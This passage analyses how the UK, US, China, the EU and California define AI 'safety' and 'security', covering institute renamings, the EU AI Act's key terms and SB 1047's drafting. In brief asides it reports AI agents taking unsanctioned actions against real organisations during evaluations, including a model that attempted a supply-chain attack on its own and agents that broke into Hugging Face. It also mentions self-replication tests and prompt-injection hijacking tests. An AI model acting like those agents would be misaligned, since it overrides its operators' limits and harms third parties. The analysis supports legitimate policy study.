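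In the same release, Kyle says that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, says that its focus "from the start has been on security". These claims are hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and discrimination among the first things to test. They are more plausible as descriptions of what the staff had been doing.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had asked for an "expansive" definition of safety in 2023, objected to the change in remit. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said that attention to bias had been "explicitly cut out" of the government institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. He said it was unclear whether the government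 still had a plan for such harms.

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) partly answered that last complaint in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He explained that his department was dealing with bias in other ways. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on solutions to bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that show whether a system is trustworthy. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but in the letter he did not assign anyone to test the most advanced models for discrimination, which the founding paper had proposed.

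The letter also corrected a misunderstanding about loss of control. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, had reported that the institute no longer appeared to be looking at the potential for AI "running amok". Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this.

This gives "security" an unusual meaning. Scholars who distinguish safety from security usually reserve "security" for deliberate attacks, so they would class an AI system that escapes its operators' control as a safety problem. The British government seems to draw the line by severity and national interest instead. On that view, a rogue model is a security matter because it could endanger the country, even if nobody intended it to.

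### What the British institute has done since

The institute's published work supports Kyle's claim better than the press release does. The institute, which still goes by AISI, lists its output since early 2024 on its blog. Its tests covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, agents, and the strength of safeguards before the change of name, and all of this work continued afterwards. The work on criminal misuse is newer, and includes a method for measuring how much a model helps with fraud and an account of how the institute is tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

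Loss of control has, if anything, become more prominent. In spring 2025 the institute released RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model can replicate itself. By February 2026 the Alignment Project, a funding programme for alignment research, had raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects. Later that year, during one of the institute's routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had, without being asked, attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its target through software the target relies on).

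The institute also kept much of its work on "societal impacts". In September 2025 it reported on whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and in December the journal *Science* published its experiments on how AI persuades people. It has also studied sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and the effect of AI on productivity at work. Someone who knew only the institute's new name would not expect any of this. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists "human influence" among the main areas of the institute's first two years of testing, alongside cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards.

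No title or summary on the blog between February 2024 and October 2026 mentions bias or discrimination. This is rough evidence, since a title doesn't cover everything in a report, and Meyer notes that the old institute had invited grant applications on how AI might reinforce social biases. Still, bias seems to have been a small part of the institute's published work even when it was officially in scope. Birtwistle was right that the government had withdrawn a commitment, though that commitment had not produced much research.

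The remit may matter more for what the institute does next. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) want the institute to help British companies become trusted providers of AI assurance. They acknowledge that this would go beyond its remit as "a security research body" and would need a political decision. Kyle named assurance as one of the areas where the government was handling fairness, so the present remit keeps the state's strongest team of AI testers mostly out of that work.

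The institute's remit also gives it no legal power to compel a developer to hand over a model, so it depends on goodwill. In September 2026, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days.

### The American institute becomes a centre for standards

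The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside NIST, published its aims in May 2024. It started from two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. It said its work covered the whole spectrum of risks, including those to national security, public safety and individual rights. Covering individual rights would have let the institute study discrimination by a hiring tool, which NIST's definition of "safe" mostly leaves out.

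The Trump administration replaced the institute in June 2025 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also inside NIST. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the centre six duties and does not mention individual rights. When it evaluates national security risks, the centre is to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

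"Demonstrable" sets a limit based on the strength of the evidence rather than the severity of the risk, but the statement does not define what counts as a demonstration. The word can naturally be read as excluding speculation about AI escaping human control, since few people could have demonstrated such an escape in June 2025. On that reading, the remit grew when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though nobody amended it. Discrimination by AI was easy to demonstrate long before 2025, but the statement omits it because it is not a national security risk.

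In other respects the remit became wider. The centre also has to:

- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and assess the state of international competition;
- look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems;
- represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

None of these appears in an engineer's definition of safety. The first measures who is ahead, and the third has a testing body take a position in a political argument. Lutnick said that people had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

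Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from reducing long-term risks towards speed and global competitiveness, and wrote that "language is never neutral" when it comes to governing AI. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the centre as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

After the president's order of September 2026 on the word "superintelligence", the centre took a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same six duties as before, with "SI" in place of "AI". The State Department extended the new term to emails, speeches and official titles but preserved existing legal language, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) in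 *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*.

### What the American centre has tested

MacKenzie's description is fair for the old institute's best-known tests, which already looked like national security work. It and the British institute jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. The two institutes concentrated on biology, cyberattacks and software development, and published nothing comparable on individual rights.

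The centre's most visible work in 2025 and 2026 was on Chinese models, and some of it had no counterpart in those earlier tests. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) summarises the centre's comparison of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones. The centre tested AI security in the narrow sense, checking whether outsiders could hijack the models by planting malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions.

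The same report found that, on a set of politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers that echoed the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini matched the best DeepSeek model at 35% lower cost on average. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, agreed with about 26% of party talking points when the centre tested it in Chinese but only 7% in English. The American centre calculates censorship scores, whereas Britain told its institute not to focus on freedom of speech.

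Later reports dealt largely with how far China was behind. The centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and NIST estimated that it was about eight months behind leading American models. Of those five subjects, only cyber is among the "demonstrable risks" in the centre's remit. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* matched a Chinese model released in June 2026 to an American one from the previous December in overall ability, and to one from February in cyber. A gap in cyber ability is relevant to safety because it indicates how soon a dangerous skill will be available in a model that anyone can download, while a gap in mathematics is mainly relevant to the competition between the two countries.

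The centre's work has become harder to follow. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found that the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and that Congress had started asking why in August. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has no permanent director. It may therefore be able to do less than the six duties in its remit suggest.

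Work on weapons has continued in public. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it built with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the questions are realistic, their answers could serve good or bad purposes, and the government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. The partnership dates from February 2025, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute, and has continued through two changes of name.

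The following month the centre asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much a model adds to what people can already do. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons uses a similar idea.

American policy now uses "AI security" in two senses. The centre is supposed to protect AI systems from hijacking and poisoning, and to find AI capabilities that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that combines the two, treating AI as both a "strategic asset" to protect and an "emerging attack vector" to defend against. A law that requires "AI security" needs to specify which kind, because a model that is very well protected against theft could still help its legitimate users build a weapon.

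### One word in Chinese

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. Speakers show which they mean by adding another word. *Shengchan anquan* is safety at work, *guojia anquan* is national security, and engineers distinguish *gongneng anquan*, the functional safety of a machine, from *xinxi anquan*, information security. The "AI" in "AI *anquan*" doesn't show which is meant, so the phrase could mean that AI doesn't hurt people, that nobody can hack it, or that it doesn't threaten the state.

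Like the Chinese word, German *Sicherheit* covers both safety and security. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement in June 2026 whose English title referred to "advanced AI safety and security". Translators can keep both meanings simply by using both words.

China's broadest official account of AI risks is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in September 2024. It is guidance and creates no legal duties. The first version divided the risks into two kinds. "Inherent" risks come from the technology itself and include unreliable outputs, biased algorithms, poisoned data and supply-chain weaknesses. "Application" risks come from how people use it and range from cyberattacks and crime to "cognitive" risks, including propaganda and feeds that show users only what they already believe.

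The first version also warned that a future AI might acquire resources by itself, replicate and try to take control from humans. It listed this among the ethical risks of applying AI, next to discrimination and disruption of the social order. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want safety researchers to treat catastrophic and social harms as part of one subject. The framework groups them together too, but gives no argument for doing so.

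Version 2.0, of September 2025, has three categories.

| Category in version 2.0 | Where the risk comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent technical risks | Models, data and systems | Unreliable outputs, bias, tampering, leaks of data |
| Application risks | The use or abuse of AI | Cyberattacks, crime, help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, manipulation of opinion |
| Derivative risks | Wider effects on society | Lost jobs, strain on resources, emotional dependence on chatbots, discrimination, loss of human control |

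The new version also explains how to grade a risk by the setting in which people use the system, how capable it is and how widely it operates. An engineer would recognise the first and third criteria. A dosing assistant can do more harm in intensive care than in a pharmacy's training room, and more in 500 hospitals than in one.

The framework covers all four versions of the dosing assistant's failure. The misread weight is an unreliable output, the tampered data is an attack, the nurse's request is criminal use, and the assistant that changes prescriptions by itself is at least a small loss of control. The framework's scope is close to that of IBM's definition, but it also includes the protection of political order.

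### How translation affects foreign readings

The official English text of the 2024 framework uses "safety" in its title and in "inherent safety risks", but "security" when it discusses supply chains. The Chinese text uses *anquan* in all these places. English readers may therefore look to Chinese policy to explain a distinction that the translators made.

The choice of translation can change how readers understand the same document. In early 2024 TC260 issued detailed requirements for companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public. The committee's own English title uses the phrase "basic security requirements", while CSET's translation uses "Basic Safety Requirements". An American official could easily take the document for a cybersecurity standard under the first title and for something like the British institute's tests under the second.

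China's requirements are partly about both safety and security, and partly about matters that are neither. They list 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert state power. Another covers discrimination, and another covers inaccurate content in sensitive services, such as a wrong dose in medical information. In one of the checks, human reviewers judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers have to be acceptable. A model could fail the same *anquan* test by giving dangerous medical advice or by criticising the political system.

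A foreign reader who sees "safety" may therefore overestimate how much China and the West agree. China signed the declaration at Britain's 2023 summit, and its framework treats loss of control as a serious risk, but its officials also count some political speech as a danger. A reader who sees "security" may dismiss the whole framework as censorship, although much of it deals with faults that engineers anywhere would want to fix. The framework's list of risks is a better guide to what it covers than either English word.

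In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to the foreign institutes, called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English. Its Chinese name puts "development" before *anquan*, which gives readers in China a different emphasis from readers abroad.

### How international texts cope

Texts that many governments have to accept tend to avoid defining "safety" and limit their subject in some other way. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, grew out of the 2023 summit. The UK government planned it as a summary of the science with no policy recommendations, so countries can endorse it while disagreeing about what to do.

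The first full edition, published in January 2025, had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second, published in February 2026, has no separate sections on these topics and covers only general-purpose AI and "emerging risks" at the frontier of its capabilities. It sorts these risks into malicious use, including crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons; malfunctions, including unreliable systems and loss of control; and systemic risks, including effects on jobs and on people's autonomy.

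This resembles the path of the British institute, but the report limits its scope to new risks, whether or not they concern national security. It therefore keeps some subjects that a security agency might drop, such as unemployment and ordinary unreliability. Like Britain's original mission to minimise surprise, this scope can exclude a serious and widespread harm because it is not new.

The institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name. Its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By February 2026, AISI was calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it met under that name in Seoul in July. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", which suits a group whose members use different terms. The British institute has "security" in its name, the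 American one has neither word, and the Australian one, founded after the other two were renamed, is an AI Safety Institute.

Institutes can agree on what a model can do more easily than on whether it is safe. In July 2026 the British and American bodies jointly tested the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found it behind the leading closed American models, although NIST reported that it beat the previous month's strongest open model on one test of the ability to exploit software flaws. The two bodies could agree on these results without first agreeing on whether a model with such skills is unsafe, a threat to security or simply a competitor.

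## The EU AI Act: safety component, serious incident and systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, does not define "AI safety." The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, lists 68 terms, including "risk," which has the same meaning as in safety engineering.

The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination, but its main duties depend on narrower terms. "Safety component" helps determine which products face the strictest rules. "Serious incident" determines what companies have to report, and "systemic risk" determines which extra duties apply to developers of the most capable models.

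Even within the Act, "safety" has more than one meaning. In "safety component" it concerns injury and damage to property. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and used the word more broadly. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell an AI system that foreseeably produces realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, unless it has adequate "technical safety measures" to prevent this. Those measures, which include output filters and training the model to refuse, protect people's dignity and privacy as well as their health.

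### Two routes to high-risk status

The Act bans a few practices outright and reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. One way a system can qualify as high-risk is by having a sensitive use listed in an annex. Software that sorts job applications is an example in the European Commission's *AI Act*. A listed system can still avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, makes that judgement first and must document its reasons, which national authorities can ask to see.

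The other route to high-risk status is through EU product safety law, which has long covered lifts, toys, medical devices and many other products. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an independent body to assess the product. The hospital's dosing assistant would probably be a medical device in its own right, so the question of whether it was a safety component would not arise.

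Under the original 2024 wording, a safety component is a part that "fulfils a safety function", or one whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for comment, treats these as separate tests. The first depends on what the provider intends the part to do, as shown by the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material. The second depends on what would happen if the part failed, regardless of intent.

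The Commission illustrates the difference with home heating. Software that adjusts combustion in a gas appliance to save fuel has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. Software that only learns a household's preferred heating times is not a safety component, because its failure could cause nothing worse than discomfort or a higher bill.

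The draft also answers two questions that NIST's definition of "safe" left open. Harm to health includes psychological trauma if it significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary tasks. Purely financial loss doesn't count as danger, so a trading program that emptied a customer's account would not qualify. However, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), which covers general principles, acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

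### Classifying the warehouse cart

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell the AI-guided warehouse cart in the EU in 2029. The cart is a machine, so EU product law covers it. The manufacturer has to examine each AI function separately, because one cart can contain both safety components and ordinary software.

| AI function | Intended purpose | Possible result of a failure | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
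| Camera system that stops the cart when a person is near | Preventing injury | The cart hits a worker | Yes, on both tests |
| Route planner that saves battery power and sets the speed on ramps | Efficiency | The cart tips over onto someone | Yes, because of what a failure could do |
| The same planner, on a cart with a mechanical speed limiter | Efficiency | Deliveries arrive late | No |
| Software that schedules recharging | Convenience | The cart stops in an aisle with a flat battery | Probably not |

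The camera is an easy case because it closely resembles one of the Commission's examples, a vision system that detects people near an industrial robot and slows or stops it. The route planner shows why the second test is necessary. If only the stated purpose mattered, a manufacturer could avoid the rules by describing a dangerous control system as a convenience feature.

A manufacturer can take the planner out of this category by adding the mechanical limiter, which prevents a software fault from causing dangerous speeds. The camera would stay in the category even if the cart also had a bumper that cut the motor on contact, because the camera's purpose would still be to prevent injury. This gives companies a reason not to add an AI camera as a second layer of protection, since they would take on duties that a competitor without one avoids.

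The last condition is independent assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows official technical standards. The European Commission still considers such a product high-risk, because the choice of procedure doesn't change how dangerous the product is. The cart's camera system is therefore high-risk if machinery law puts the cart's safety system among the products that need this extra scrutiny.

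The provider of a high-risk system must normally manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and give buyers proper instructions. The system must allow human oversight and be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The provider also needs a quality management system and must keep monitoring the product after selling it. For the cart, this could mean showing that the camera recognises workers who are crouching or wearing dark clothes.

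However, the cart's manufacturer would not owe most of these duties under the AI Act itself. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved machinery into a group of products to which most of the Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission must now write matching requirements into machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Cars were already in this group. The Commission counts lane assistance as a possible safety component, even if it is sold as a convenience, because a fault could steer the car into a collision. The detailed requirements for its manufacturer would be in car law.

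The Act's rules still apply directly to lifts. If a company uses AI to time a lift's doors so that people travel faster, and a malfunction could injure a passenger, the software can be a safety component, subject to the full set of duties.

### What the omnibus changed

The boundary was controversial because the 2024 Act didn't define "safety function", so a manufacturer could reasonably worry that any AI inside a regulated machine had one. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council accepted that the definition of "safety component" did not give providers "the necessary clarity" and could make more systems high-risk than the danger justified.

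The amendment kept the two tests and explained the first. A component now has a safety function if it is meant to prevent or reduce danger to people's health and safety or to property. The Commission had published almost the same explanation in its draft guidelines in May, so the amendment mostly gave that interpretation legal force.

A new paragraph excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. The next paragraph overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Software that adjusts a gas flame is therefore still a safety component if its failure could cause a fire. The omnibus clarifies the simpler test, which is what a system is used for, but gives companies little help with the harder one, predicting what a failure could do.

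The new wording is also unclear about property. The definition of a safety component covers danger to property, but the paragraph that brings excluded systems back in mentions only health and safety. Suppose a fault in a cart's route planner could send the cart into shelves of glassware in a warehouse with no people in it. The definition seems to include the planner, but the new exclusion seems to leave it out. A court may have to decide which prevails.

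One change in the omnibus clearly narrows the high-risk category. If a product needs independent assessment only because of risks such as radio interference, that requirement no longer makes its AI components high-risk.

The changes to the dates were larger. High-risk rules for the listed uses, such as hiring, were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and will now apply on 2 December 2027. The rules for regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first old deadline.

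Many older systems will have even longer. A company that sells the first copy of a dosing assistant before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The Act could therefore protect patients at a public hospital years before it protects patients at a private hospital that uses the same software.

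### Serious incident

A "serious incident", in the text the European Commission publishes, is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

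The provider of a high-risk system has to report a serious incident, usually to a national authority. If a company builds the system on its own general-purpose model, it generally reports to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the AI Office informs the national authority. The European Parliament and Council excluded regulated products from this arrangement, so the maker of a dosing assistant would still report a fatal error to a national authority, even if the assistant ran on the maker's own model.

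A single death is enough to make an incident serious. The duty to report serious incidents also covers ordinary high-risk products, whereas California's SB 53 requires incident reports only from frontier developers. If the cart fails to detect a worker who jumps clear, the failure has endangered a person, which matters when deciding whether the camera is a safety component. But the near miss is not a serious incident unless it leads to one of the listed results.

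The definition covers causes other than malfunction. If the dosing assistant recommends too much of a drug, a tired doctor approves it and the patient dies, the assistant has indirectly contributed to the death. It is less certain whether the definition covers the nurse who asks for an untraceable lethal dose. The assistant would have worked as built, but the definition lists "incident" separately from "malfunctioning", and "incident" could include deliberate misuse.

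The Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment to be serious, but sets no such threshold for a breach of fundamental rights. Read literally, one unlawful rejection by a biased hiring tool would be a serious incident. This strict rule is hard to apply, because the company that sold the tool may never see an employer's decisions, and whether a rejection was unlawful may remain unclear until a court decides.

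The reporting duty applies to high-risk systems, so it will have little effect until the rules that classify them start to apply in December 2027.

### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

"Systemic risk" applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, rather than to products built for one purpose. The definition has three main parts:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models.
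2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale through the companies and products that use the models.

The Act's definition of "systemic risk" covers accidents, misuse and loss of control, and includes many more kinds of harm than "safety component" does. It sets no numerical threshold for deaths or damage, unlike the framework OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and EU requirements. However, it only includes risks "specific to" advanced capabilities. A biased hiring model could harm applicants across Europe, but a developer could argue that this risk falls outside the definition because much weaker systems discriminate too.

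The European Commission's text defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the technology improves. On its own, it would let a model leave the category because its competitors had improved, even though the model was as dangerous as before. The 2024 Act adds a fixed measure, presuming that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher.

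The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Read literally, this might exclude the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. A regulator could argue that the exception isn't meant for a model on its way to release.

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't set out in detail how to do this. Much of that detail is in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025.

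The Code makes the broad definition easier to use by naming four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The four named risks closely match those in Google DeepMind's framework and do not include discrimination, so in practice the Code focuses mostly on the kinds of harm that frontier developers already test for.

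Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework that explains how it will manage these risks, and reports serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a less familiar requirement, that each company assign internal responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The company must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power.

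That study appeared in October 2026, more than a year after the Code. It focuses on the four jobs because they need more clarification than anything else in that part of the Code. For example, a company could name the same manager as both owner and overseer of a risk, leaving nobody to challenge that manager's judgement. The study includes a detailed checklist to help companies interpret the requirement.

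The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. They have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The omnibus did not postpone these rules or change the definition of systemic risk.

### Standards, and the problem of fundamental rights

The Act leaves much of its technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, following the Code of Practice does not give a company this presumption, and the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose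 models.

The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended it to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both deadlines. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in July 2026, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliament describes the rest as still under development.

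Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Under the AI Act, they can do this for a product with a high-risk AI component only if standards or Commission specifications cover all the Act's technical requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity. The new standard covers quality management, which is a separate requirement. If no other standards or specifications are available by August 2028, these manufacturers will need an outside assessor.

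Fundamental rights are harder to standardise than physical hazards. For a lift, a standard can limit how hard a closing door may press on a passenger, and engineers can measure the force. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30% of male applicants and 24% of female applicants. A standard can specify how to calculate the gap, but not whether the gap is unlawful. Under EU law, that can depend on whether the employer's selection criteria serve a legitimate aim and are necessary to achieve it, which differs from job to job.

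Unlike testing a lift door, measuring discrimination can also interfere with the right to privacy. To find out whether the dosing assistant gives one ethnic group too little pain relief, its developer may need to know patients' ethnicity, which privacy law specially protects. The omnibus allows developers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards.

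Some of these questions are political, as is the question of how much physical risk a society should accept. So it matters who writes the standards and whether the public can follow the work. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on this (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Moving machinery out of the Act's direct rules raises a similar problem. The Commission has to add "health and safety requirements" to machinery law, and these must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and give consistent protection. Some of the AI Act's requirements also protect people from discrimination, so the Commission will have to decide how much of that protection fits into a law about machine safety.

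### Which delays came from unclear terms

"Safety component" is the clearest example of the extra work an unclear term creates. The Commission had to explain the definition in guidelines, and the legislature had to amend it before the high-risk rules had applied to any product. The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission appears not to have published one by early December. The draft will need changes because it uses the old definition and describes the rules for machinery as they stood before the omnibus.

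The delayed guidelines cover the long list of high-risk uses as well as that one term, so the term alone should not be blamed for the whole delay. In IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a Commission spokesperson attributes part of the delay to the time needed to consider feedback from companies and others.

The European Parliament and Council justified postponing the high-risk rules by citing the late arrival of standards, specifications and guidance, and slow progress in setting up national authorities. They did not cite the unclear definition as a reason. Businesses, including more than 110 based in the EU, also lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP.

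Unclear wording may have slowed the standards too, although the evidence for this is thin. The Commission requested them more than a year before the final Act was published, so the committees began writing standards for a law whose text could still change. But a perfect definition of "safety component" would not have produced the missing standards or set up the national authorities, and companies would still have had reason to ask for a delay.

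## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislators took a narrower approach than the EU's. They twice tried to regulate only the most powerful models, because of the disasters those models might cause. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. Neither bill defines "AI safety", but each defines a kind of "safety incident" that companies must report. Those definitions depend on other terms that changed from draft to draft.

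### "Hazardous capability" and "positive safety determination"

The version of SB 1047 that senators considered in April 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and any others likely to perform about as well. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) sets out two new terms that this version relied on.

A model had a "hazardous capability" if somebody could use it to enable any of these harms:

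- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million in damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats of comparable severity.

The capability counted only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model.

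A "positive safety determination" was a developer's finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. The developer had to decide before training whether it could make this finding and, if so, certify it under penalty of perjury. A developer that couldn't make the finding had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down and follow a written safety protocol.

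The early version of SB 1047 used a different idea of safety from an engineer's. The maker of a warehouse cart estimates how often it will hit someone. Under the bill, a developer had to ask whether its model could help cause a disaster at all, even after outside experts had modified it. That question is sensible if one misuse could kill thousands of people, but it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, especially before the model exists.

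By June the bill called the finding a "limited duty exemption", but the timing problem remained. The California Chamber of Commerce called it a "perpetual catch-22", since a developer had to test a model to know whether it qualified, but had to know whether it qualified before training it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) quotes and accepts this objection, and the committee removed the exemption. But the Chamber went too far in concluding that the bill would stop companies from training frontier models altogether. In the April version, a developer without a positive safety determination could still train its model under the safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

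### From capability to "critical harm"

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found several other faults in the wording. The bill alternated between "hazardous capability" and "critical harm", and defined the second only by reference to the first. The committee rewrote the bill to use only "critical harm".

It also removed the condition that the harm be much harder to cause without the model. The committee pointed out that, with this condition, the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the bill's sponsors had wanted to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee wrote a narrower exception for such information.

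Another problem was that the bill told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee consulted a dictionary and concluded that this arguably required developers only to try their best not to release the model, so it substituted a plain prohibition.

SB 1047 set a clear threshold for fine-tuning (training a model further on new data), but it may have been too high. If another company fine-tuned a covered model, the original developer stayed responsible until that company had used 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the amount that made a model "covered". The committee compared this with figures for GPT-4, which OpenAI had reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. OpenAI said its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of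 the original training data. Another company could therefore change a model's behaviour long before becoming responsible for it.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covers mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covers mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acts with limited human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. It keeps the clause on other grave harms of comparable severity. It does not define "mass casualties", so a developer could not have known whether an attack that killed 20 people would count.

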